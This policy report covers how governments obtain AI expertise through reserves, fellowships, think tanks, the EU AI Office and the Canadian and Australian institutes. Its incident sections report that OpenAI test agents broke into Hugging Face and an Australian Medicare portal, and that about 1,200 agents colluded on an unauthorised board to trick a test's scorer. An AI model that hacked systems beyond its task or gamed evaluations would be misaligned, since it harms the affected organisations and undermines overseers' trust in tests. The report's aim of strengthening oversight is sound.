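An outside expert's employer has to agree to release them and decide whether to keep paying them. Under the existing scheme for borrowing staff from universities and non-profit organisations, the employer can end the assignment at any time.

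A first Top Secret clearance costs the agency a little over $5,000 at the lowest rate, so clearing 200 people would cost at least $1 million. Agencies also judge past drug use differently, which could exclude many Silicon Valley candidates. O'Brien and colleagues want common rules and more waivers for experts who pose little risk.

Former officials warned that civilian reserves easily become confused about who is in charge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that reservists and the agencies train together, perhaps twice a year and close to the big AI conferences that many reservists attend anyway.

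One office would decide where experts go when they are called up, so that agencies do not compete for the same person. The researchers compare four places to put it. The White House would attract good people, but a new president might abandon the programme. The Energy Department has strong scientists, although emergency response is not its main work. Homeland Security has the emergency powers but a poor reputation with some recruits. NIST has AI expertise but little experience of crises.

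Reservists would become "special government employees", who may serve up to 130 days in a year and keep their outside salary. The researchers also want them to have job protection like that of military reservists. A law creating the reserve should specify who pays if a reservist shuts down a hospital's computers by mistake, because few people will volunteer if such a mistake could bankrupt them.

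**Release.** The agency ends the reservist's access to its systems and records what they learned. A former reservist may never represent anyone before the government in a specific case they worked on. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's lawyers read the rule more strictly and say it bars returning staff from any involvement in the case.

A reserve like this would cost far less than the same number of permanent staff, even after paying for an office to run it and for its exercises. If 200 reservists trained for four days a year at the highest General Schedule rate, their pay would come to about $600,000. At IFP's estimate of $456,000 per person, 200 permanent staff would cost about $91 million.

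### Existing models and the Tech Force Reserve

The Federal Emergency Management Agency signs contracts for goods and services before a disaster, to use when one happens. O'Brien and colleagues want similar contracts for AI experts, who would bill the government only for the hours they worked. Contractors avoid most of the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to employees. But the experts interviewed estimated that an order under an existing contract takes weeks, and sometimes one or two months, so contractors would not start work within four days unless the agency had negotiated faster terms.

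Federal guidance also requires agencies to have permanent staff who can check a contractor's advice and propose alternatives. An agency with no AI experts of its own could hire excellent outsiders and still be unable to supervise them.

In a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood, Cole Salvador and Jack Crovitz propose a Tech Force Reserve, whose members would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Congress would provide $100 million for pay and clearances in a trial at the Pentagon. At the top General Schedule rate, that would cover about 970 people each serving the full 130 days for one year. The defence secretary could start a smaller trial under existing law.

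The reservist proposal is mainly meant to help the Pentagon adopt AI without interrupting people's careers. Reservists would probably work more regularly than members of an emergency corps and so know their agency better. But they might be busy with other projects when an emergency began, so the Pentagon would have to decide in advance which work could stop.

### The response to Claude Mythos

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, because criminals could use its ability to find weaknesses in software. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, had no access on 21 April, although some other agencies were already using the model. The NSA used the model from April into June despite a federal ban on Anthropic's products, according to the trade publication CPO Magazine.

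Several senior technology officials complained that the White House had given them no guidance on adopting Mythos, Defense One (2026) reported. CISA received full access in June, about two months after the first organisations. An anonymous official said the White House cyber office had still not told CISA how to use the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Days later the government imposed its export controls on the successor model, Mythos 5.

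California's emergency services office, Cal OES, issued its own bulletin on 28 April. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) explained what the model could do and who could use it. This basic information was useful, but a water company could not find the weak points in its network from a bulletin.

A reserve could have supplied CISA with people experienced in using such models, who could have checked which of the reported weaknesses were real and helped agencies fix the worst ones first. But CISA could not have given them the model in April, and in June it still lacked instructions for using it, so reservists would have had to wait for the same decisions as CISA's own staff. The government could have saved more time by securing an advance agreement to give CISA access on the same day as the first outside user, and by making one named official responsible for the instructions.

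### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents attacked it over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Much of this activity was about tricking the automatic scorer of a hacking test.

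OpenAI and outside investigators published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The outside investigators were two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices (METR, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). One of them wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had started a week before OpenAI revealed important details at Black Hat, a security conference.

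None of the three was a government employee. OpenAI did not pay them, but it provided the roughly $400,000 worth of model access they used, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. They stated that, except where noted in their report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is valuable, but the investigation still depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

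A government reserve might well have chosen the same investigators, since O'Brien and colleagues had named both METR and Redwood Research as sources of talent the year before. But the government could have added more people. If all three investigators were present on all six days, they had 18 working days between them to review more than 70,000 messages and files. A team of 20 would have had 120. Reservists with clearances could also have compared the attack with classified intelligence and quickly warned other companies that ran similar tests.

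If OpenAI had refused to share its records, the government would have needed legal power to demand them. Joining a reserve does not give an expert that power, and without it, reservists would have entered OpenAI's offices on much the same terms as METR did. Congress could solve this by requiring developers to preserve the logs of serious incidents and show them to investigators.

### Conflicts, competing demands and lost practice

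The people who best understand a failed model usually work for the company that made it. But special government employees still need a waiver to take part in a case that directly affects their own or their employer's finances. So an OpenAI engineer in the reserve would normally have to stay out of an investigation of OpenAI, and a rival's engineer could also have a conflict of interest.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that short service and narrow technical tasks reduce the danger. This is only partly convincing, because even a three-day diagnosis can determine whether the company or its customer gets the blame. The engineer could instead explain the system as a company witness, while people with no financial interest in the result write the conclusions. The reserve would then need enough members from universities, research centres and non-profits to investigate any developer without help from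 its rivals.

Employers may also refuse to release people in the crisis for which the government needs them. A cyberattack on many companies would make each of them need its own security engineers more. If the government needed 20 people and expected 40 percent of its reservists to be available, it would need about 50 on the list. It should recruit more than that, since a widespread attack could keep most of them with their employers at the same time. Limiting the number of reservists from each company would help if only one company were in trouble, but much less if the whole industry were attacked.

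A reserve can also weaken in years without an emergency. Its members change jobs, their clearances lapse and the officials who knew them leave. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for its AI Corps in 2024, and a number of them have since left. Two exercises a year would keep contact details current but might not keep members familiar with an agency's systems. Regular part-time service, as proposed for the Tech Force Reserve, could help. An emergency reservist could spend a week each year testing models at the federal testing centre. The agency would get useful work from them and could check that their pass and computer account still worked.

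## Think tanks, fellowships and advice to legislatures

Governments also get outside help when there is no emergency, mostly from think tanks, university centres and fellows whom outside organisations pay to work in government offices. Legislatures rely on this help more than ministries do, because almost all government AI testers work for the executive.

### What outside bodies supply

Civil servants spend most of their time on decisions that are already due, so outside researchers are often the first to study a problem. In 2025, for example, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a reserve of AI experts. One of their scenarios was an AI agent escaping during a test, and OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face the following year.

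Outside bodies also draft bills that a legislator can introduce almost unchanged. In July, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a federal advisory body, published the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a complete draft bill on scientific advice to Congress. It included an email address for members who might want to sponsor the bill. Other groups estimate costs, as IFP did for the American testing centre.

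Think tanks give specialists somewhere to work between government posts. Jason Matheny, for example, was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, then oversaw technology policy in the Biden White House, and later ran RAND, a large research institute. Without such jobs, an expert who left when the administration changed would probably go to a company and might not return to government.

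Researchers outside government can also criticise it more freely. After Pete Waterman wrote publicly about Tech Force's hiring problems, his agency put him on leave. A think-tank researcher could have written the same post at little risk, but might hesitate to criticise a funder.

### The main kinds of body

Many of these bodies have received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported the grants below in an October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

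- Large research institutes such as RAND cover many subjects and often work under government contracts. In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million for research on AI and biosecurity.
- University centres combine research with access to academics. CSET opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, which added $42 million in 2021.
- AI policy groups, including IFP, GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concentrate on fewer subjects. Some also train future staff. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* offers three months in Washington to carry out a research project on AI policy.
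- Institutes close to a party or political movement include the America First Policy Institute on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left. The Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative congressional staff in AI policy.

These bodies broadly agree that the government needs more technical staff and has to hire them faster, but they differ on what to do first. The America First Policy Institute favours looser hiring rules, short tours and part-time reservists, while Brookings puts more weight on permanent technologists and better career ladders. IFP wants more money for one testing centre. *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Roisman and colleagues, 2025) summarises private discussions that CSET and two other Georgetown centres held with officials, companies and academics in 2024. Participants wanted senior managers to spend more of their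 own time on AI recruitment, and agencies to employ people who guide candidates through hiring.

Agreement among think tanks is better evidence when they have different funders and politics. RAND, CSET and the Center for a New American Security have all taken money from Open Philanthropy, so a view they share may partly reflect what that funder chose to support. The Center for American Progress and the free-market R Street Institute have both backed a new technology office for Congress, though they disagree about much else.

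### How far one proposal got

In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked in the Biden White House, emailed several people a detailed plan to license developers of advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final.

Matheny had recommended licensing to the House Science Committee, and by October Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had included it in a framework for AI legislation. That month Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Biden signed his executive order on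 AI on 30 October.

The email is good evidence that RAND's plan reached Congress before the senators adopted a similar idea. It does not show that they took the idea from RAND, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also urged Congress to license AI companies. The link to Biden's order depends on a claim by RAND's chief, who had a reason to tell his staff that their work mattered. The order did not require a licence, so RAND's plan can have influenced it only partly.

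Better proof would be a draft containing an outsider's wording that also appears in the final text, or an account from the official who wrote that text, but governments rarely publish either.

### How placement fellowships work

A placement fellowship puts a specialist in a government office for a fixed period while another organisation usually pays the salary. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the process at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022:

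1. Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. The deadline for the 2027 group was 30 August 2026.
2. From January to March, the fellows train part-time and online in how the government works and how to write policy memos.
3. In April and May they apply to offices that interest them. Horizon makes introductions, but the offices decide whom to take.
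4. They usually start in the summer and stay for a year, with the possibility of a second term. Junior fellows stay for six months and can work only at think tanks.

Horizon pays $78,000 a year to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows, plus a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits. The host office directs the fellow's work.

The process takes at least nine months, much longer than the average federal hire, although applicants can keep their jobs for most of that time. Fellowships can also move quickly. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning specialist, interviewed with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) on 15 August 2023, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August, according to Wagstaff (2026). She then advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI. In 2026 Horizon opened a faster programme for AI security jobs in the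 executive branch, Opportunity Desk reported.

TechCongress places early-career technologists only in Congress. According to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, fellows choose an office with the programme's help and report to one of that office's senior staff. They write memos, do research and prepare hearings. The programme aims to send equal numbers of fellows to each party.

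| | Horizon | TechCongress | AAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 80 fellows placed since 2022 | 15 fellows in 2026, against a target of 20 | 281 fellows in 2024–25, across all sciences |
| Hosts | Congress, agencies and think tanks | Congress | All three branches of government |
| Usual length | 6 or 12 months | One year | One year |
| Known sources of money | Foundations and charitable funds | Foundations, including Knight | Varies: host agencies, companies |

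The Horizon figures come from a job advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, and the AAAS figures come from its *Program History*. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* gives the 2026 total. The Knight Foundation gave TechCongress $1 million in 2018 and $2.25 million in 2022, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2021). The US development agency hosted AAAS fellows under a contract, and Google and Microsoft helped pay for AAAS's AI fellows in Congress, according to Bordelon's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023).

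Horizon says more than 90 percent of its former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. This figure includes jobs at think tanks, so the share working in government may be lower. AAAS reports different outcomes, including that 76 percent of its alumni continued to advocate for a specific policy. Neither figure measures the effect of the fellowship itself, since people who apply for such programmes already want to work in policy.

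Founders Pledge, which advises donors, interviewed fellows and policy specialists for its review, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to draw confident conclusions about their careers. It also recommends Horizon to donors, so its review is only partly independent. Researchers could learn more by following applicants who narrowly missed selection and comparing their careers with those of the fellows, and by asking host offices which decisions they would have made differently without a fellow.

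### What Congress lost in 1995

In parliamentary systems, civil servants develop much of the policy that legislators vote on. The US Congress writes more of its own laws, often with staff who have no technical background. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says congressional staff come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI", according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

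Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on such questions. Committees requested studies, OTA staff carried them out and panels of outside experts reviewed them. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced by party, approved the reports. The office had produced about 750 reports by 1995, when the Republican majority under Newt Gingrich closed it as part of a drive for smaller government.

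OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, though not all of it concerned AI. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That would be about 357 lobbyists.

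Members of Congress have tried to bring OTA back for more than two decades. In a 2018 paper for R Street, Kevin Kosar and Zach Graves proposed rebuilding a version of it. The House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to do so in May 2019 (Behrens, 2019, *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*), but the office never reopened. In 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025), which would pay for about 13 people at IFP's cost per person. Graves now thinks a proper replacement would cost closer to $100 million a year.

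In 2019 Congress's auditor, GAO, partly replaced OTA by setting up a science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. The R Street paper appeared in 2018, but legislators such as Rush Holt, a physicist, had been making the same argument since the 2000s. The paper may have helped, but nobody can show that it was decisive.

Opponents of a new OTA say GAO and the Congressional Research Service already do enough. Kosar, now at the American Enterprise Institute, calls GAO's team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft bill would make the team permanent in law. The commission's companion bill, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would give Congress a science adviser with a renewable five-year term.

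Expanding GAO's team would probably be the quickest option, because it already has staff and experience. But a House committee voted in 2025 to cut GAO's budget by almost half, according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, an article by the advocacy group CSRL. A committee vote is only one stage of the budget process, but it shows that advisers inside GAO could lose their funding too. The 34 members who asked for OTA funding that year were all Democrats, so a new office probably has a better chance when their party controls the House.

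Germany kept its parliamentary technology office, and six months after ChatGPT's launch it became one of the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI. The speed is impressive, but it does not show whether the study helped German legislators make better decisions.

### Checking an executive that has the testers

A legislature can check the executive without building its own laboratory, but it needs a right to see test results and a few people who can judge whether the tests were sound. Suppose an agency tells a committee that a new model failed the simulated 32-step network attack. A specialist on the committee's staff would ask how many attempts the testers made, which tools the model had and how many steps its best attempt completed, details the committee probably wouldn't hear otherwise.

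Permanent committee staff are best placed to ask such questions because they also know the law and the agencies. A fellowship can help a committee recruit them. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, hired its Horizon fellow full-time.

Congress can give itself a legal right to information, as it did for the Pentagon's AGI committee. It could likewise require CAISSI to send its full results to the relevant committees, including results that the White House will not let it publish. Some committee staff would need security clearance, since the NSA's results are classified.

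For a second opinion, a committee could ask GAO to examine the test, or it could pay a university group to repeat part of it. The university group would also need access to the model, which developers now grant voluntarily. If officials refused to answer, Congress could withhold money, but it would have to choose the target carefully, because cutting CAISI's small budget would punish the testers for a decision made in the White House.

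Congress also needs advisers to design the testing centre. A congressional technology office could have estimated the budget and staff numbers that Jay Obernolte lacked for his amendments.

### Does outside money shape the advice?

Horizon has attracted the most criticism. It received $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which uses US tax filings. Good Ventures, another foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent. Another 47 percent came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from other donors.

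Some critics suspect a commercial motive. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that a licensing system would favour large companies that could afford to comply. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest.

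Open Philanthropy denied any profit motive and said rules for frontier models would mainly burden the richest developers. Moskovitz promised to give any return on his Anthropic investment to philanthropy. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly opposed licensing in June 2023. This makes it less likely that the advisers were simply promoting Anthropic's interests, but they may have been promoting OpenAI's, since Altman supported licensing.

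Other critics worry more about priorities than profit. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that talk of catastrophe would use up Congress's limited attention and leave present harms such as bias unaddressed. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for their beliefs or promote particular policies. But a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview.

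Fellows have also worked on subjects that matter to these funders. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. However, the Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have also published essays disputing the more apocalyptic claims about AI.

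Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, answers that offices should have permanent experts of their own and that fellowships fill a gap until they do. Companies also try to fill that gap. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that in 2026 an industry group flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Industry money also goes to both sides of the wider political fight over AI rules. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped fund a campaign group that favours lighter rules, while Anthropic pledged $20 million to a group that favours stricter ones.

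The evidence shows that a few funders have strongly influenced which experts reach government and which subjects they study, but not that these funders dictated the advice or changed a particular law. Their influence over subjects matters even if every fellow is honest, because a congressional office with a fellow working on catastrophic risk and nobody working on employment will probably understand catastrophic risk better.

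Disclosure would help if it included the original donors behind the pass-through funds, but it would not change who pays. Stretton's rule would remove the most obvious conflicts, but it could exclude most privately funded AI fellows, since most people who pay for AI expertise have views on AI policy. Congress could instead pay for the fellows itself and choose the subjects. At Horizon's middle rate, including stipends, 100 fellows would cost about $15 million a year before training and administration.

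## How the European Union and smaller democracies build and share expertise

The US Congress could afford 100 AI fellows, but many smaller democracies would struggle to find 100 qualified people. Their hospitals, tax offices and power companies still use many of the same AI systems as American ones and face the same kinds of attack.

Testing a model takes as much work in a small country as in a large one. Suppose a small institute has ten testers, and assessing one model for one kind of risk takes five of them two months. The institute can complete 12 assessments a year. If each model needs checks for five kinds of risk, the institute can fully assess only two models a year. Four such institutes could cover nine by dividing the work, if they trusted each other's results and developers let them share their findings.

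A regulator with strong legal powers still needs enough staff to use them. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) distinguish a state's formal authority from its practical ability to use it. They point out that a regulator can order a company to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether the company has complied. The European Union is a useful case because it has strong legal powers over AI developers but a fairly small staff.

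### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces much of the EU's AI Act and lets 27 countries pool their experts in one body. In May 2024 the Commission planned for more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In autumn 2025 the office had just over 125 and hoped to hire another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. But in 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, still gave the figure as "more than 140" (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

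Just over 40 of these people work in the AI Safety unit, and most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office's total headcount is a poor measure of its capacity to test models because the office also has other units, such as one that the European Commission's website lists as "Excellence in AI and Robotics".

The Commission expects to recruit about 40 more people during 2027 to strengthen enforcement, if the budget allows (European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026)). It is looking for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so only some of the recruits will test models. All of them will be contract agents, who can stay for up to six years, three times as long as a Tech Force term, but somebody moving to Brussels will start with only a one-year contract. In a similar post for a lawyer, nine months of that year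 are probation (European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026)).

Applicants must be EU citizens and know two EU languages. They register in a central database, fill in a separate form and wait for a suitable vacancy. They must also pass a multiple-choice test before the Commission can hire them. Someone who applied by the September 2026 deadline could wait more than a year for a post that opens in late 2027.

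Transformer found that the European AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which staff pay little tax. UK AISI's top salary is about $188,500 before tax. An older notice from the Office offered legal and policy officers €4,100 to €8,600 a month, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024). András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the rigid pay scales make it hard to attract people from companies.

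Hiring takes several months, and some candidates have accepted other jobs while they waited. Political pressure to balance nationalities slows recruitment further, according to Transformer. In its notice for the lawyer's post, the Commission encourages applications from 14 underrepresented countries but reserves no posts for them.

Senior posts have taken even longer to fill. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until enforcement began in August 2026 (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). The office has still recruited some strong people, including a researcher from Oxford and RAND, a Google employee and a member of UK AISI.

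### The scientific panel

A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the national authorities that enforce other parts of the AI Act. The panel gives the office access to expertise it could not afford to employ permanently.

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete risk to the EU or is powerful enough to fall under the act's stricter rules for "systemic risk".

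If panel members found that a freely downloadable model could complete the simulated 32-step network attack, their alert would have to describe the facts, explain their reasons and name a contact at the developer. The office would inform a board of representatives from the member states, and could then demand documents or test the model. But the act does not require the office to do either, so the panel could face the same problem as CAISI, whose findings nobody in Washington had to respond to.

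Panel members can ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer, but the Commission can refuse. The panel held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began, so it is too early to judge how well the alerts work.

### Staffing and enforcement powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to general-purpose models for testing and order developers to reduce a risk. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. The British and American institutes have no comparable powers.

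Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 staff. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Even if all 40 planned recruits joined the safety unit, it would have only about 80 people. The compliance unit also does some of the supervision, so the real shortfall may be smaller.

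Legal powers save the office some work. It can make a developer hand over its own test results, and the AI Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to run evaluations. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who could tell it which results to examine more closely.

A specialist still has to check what the company submits, and would probably have to help defend the finding if the Commission imposed a fine and the company challenged it in court. Outside evaluators can provide only limited help because, according to Lawfare, those qualified to assess frontier models are even scarcer than the office's own staff.

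The current staff of forty can probably review companies' documents and investigate a few serious cases. They are probably too few to test every advanced model regularly for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, all of which the act covers.

### Canada: smaller budgets and less access

Canada and Australia have set up institutes that lack powers like the Commission's. When Canada's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, the government promised it C$50 million over five years. That is about US$7 million a year, which would pay for about 15 people at IFP's estimate of American costs, or somewhat more at Canadian salaries. Australia promised A$29.9 million for its institute, which opened in early 2026.

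The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that a government would find it very difficult to match AI companies' technical expertise, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He said that companies can pay much higher salaries because investors are hoping for AGI, and that correcting the imbalance would take a long time.

Krueger put more emphasis on access to information. He said that perhaps five years earlier, companies had published most of their research, so outside scientists understood how the most advanced systems worked and could help check their safety. The companies now publish very little. He wants independent experts to be able to test a model and to see the data and methods used to build it, the safeguards around it and how the company monitors its use.

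Krueger's plan would help a small country more than a pay rise for a few testers, because academics could examine material that only company staff can see now. But the plan also needs a law or an agreement that makes companies share that material. Canada alone would find it harder than the EU to insist on this, because a company would lose less by leaving the Canadian market.

### What Australia could detect by itself

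In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, then read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

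The table follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
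| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the national cyber intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

The government does not appear to have detected anything during the first 83 days. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). The government has not published what they found.

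Services Australia responded much better once it had read the email. Its staff and penetration testers, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, confirmed the flaw within four days. They also began checking the server's logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI had not reported.

The break-in seems to have gone undetected more because of weaknesses in ordinary computer security than because of a lack of frontier AI experts. The portal was outdated, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and Kwon described the attack as "not super-sophisticated". A 2024 audit had found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective" (Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*). Before the break-in became known, the Home Affairs department had told agencies to fix neglected security basics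 and said they did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected (iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). That advice holds up fairly well in this case, because a team that tested models for dangerous abilities would not have been watching the portal's logs.

Australia needed OpenAI's help to find out how far the problem extended. Server logs may show a break-in, but not what the agent's task was or which other sites it tried. OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised chips to search some 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, which cost more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, the EU AI Office's entire budget, which Transformer puts at €46.5 million, would last about 110 days.

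The AI Safety Institute could have helped question OpenAI, but the people handling the incident did not contact it. Nine days after the email, a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had involved the institute. The agency's head of cybersecurity replied that it had not, because the first task had been to confirm the flaw and fix it. That priority was sensible, but calling the institute would not have delayed the repair.

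### What Australia has changed

The Australian government took the portal offline and asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected website. It also ordered departments to review the security of their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). These steps could close similar security holes, but moving one portal does not help an agency detect later attacks.

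On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to tell the government immediately when their models "go rogue". According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendation is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. Another recommendation is to explore a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The review does not create a duty to report or set a date for one (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026)).

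Albanese also promised a new AI safety regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose large penalties (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. If parliament passes it, the regulator will need the same scarce experts as the EU AI Office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

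The clearest improvement so far has come from OpenAI. Kwon said an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not, which let the company tell New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Such warnings depend on the developer noticing the incident and choosing to report it, so governments will not get one when a criminal uses a downloadable model.

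For faster notice to help, someone must also read it promptly. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that attackers now exploit a newly found weakness within about ten hours, but OpenAI's email sat in the public inbox for more than 35. A reporting law should therefore name an office that responds at night and at weekends, and require that office to tell the AI Safety Institute as well as the cyber agencies.

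### Pooling expertise across borders

Democracies outside the EU can share some of the work without creating a common regulator. Their institutes meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, known until December 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The OECD notes that the AI Office represents the Commission in the network. The network cannot force developers to provide access or members to act on results.

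**Joint tests.** Institutes run agreed tests on the same model and compare the results. The network's first joint test, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, so the testers did not need special access from Meta. Comparing results can reveal mistakes in the testing. If one team found that a model often completed the 32-step network attack and another found it never did, the second team might have used worse scaffolding.

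**Shared methods.** A small institute can use UK AISI's published Inspect software instead of building its own, and spend its limited time on tests in the local language or on systems that its country's agencies use. But institutes have to keep some test questions private, because a developer could train a model on the published ones and make the model's score meaningless.

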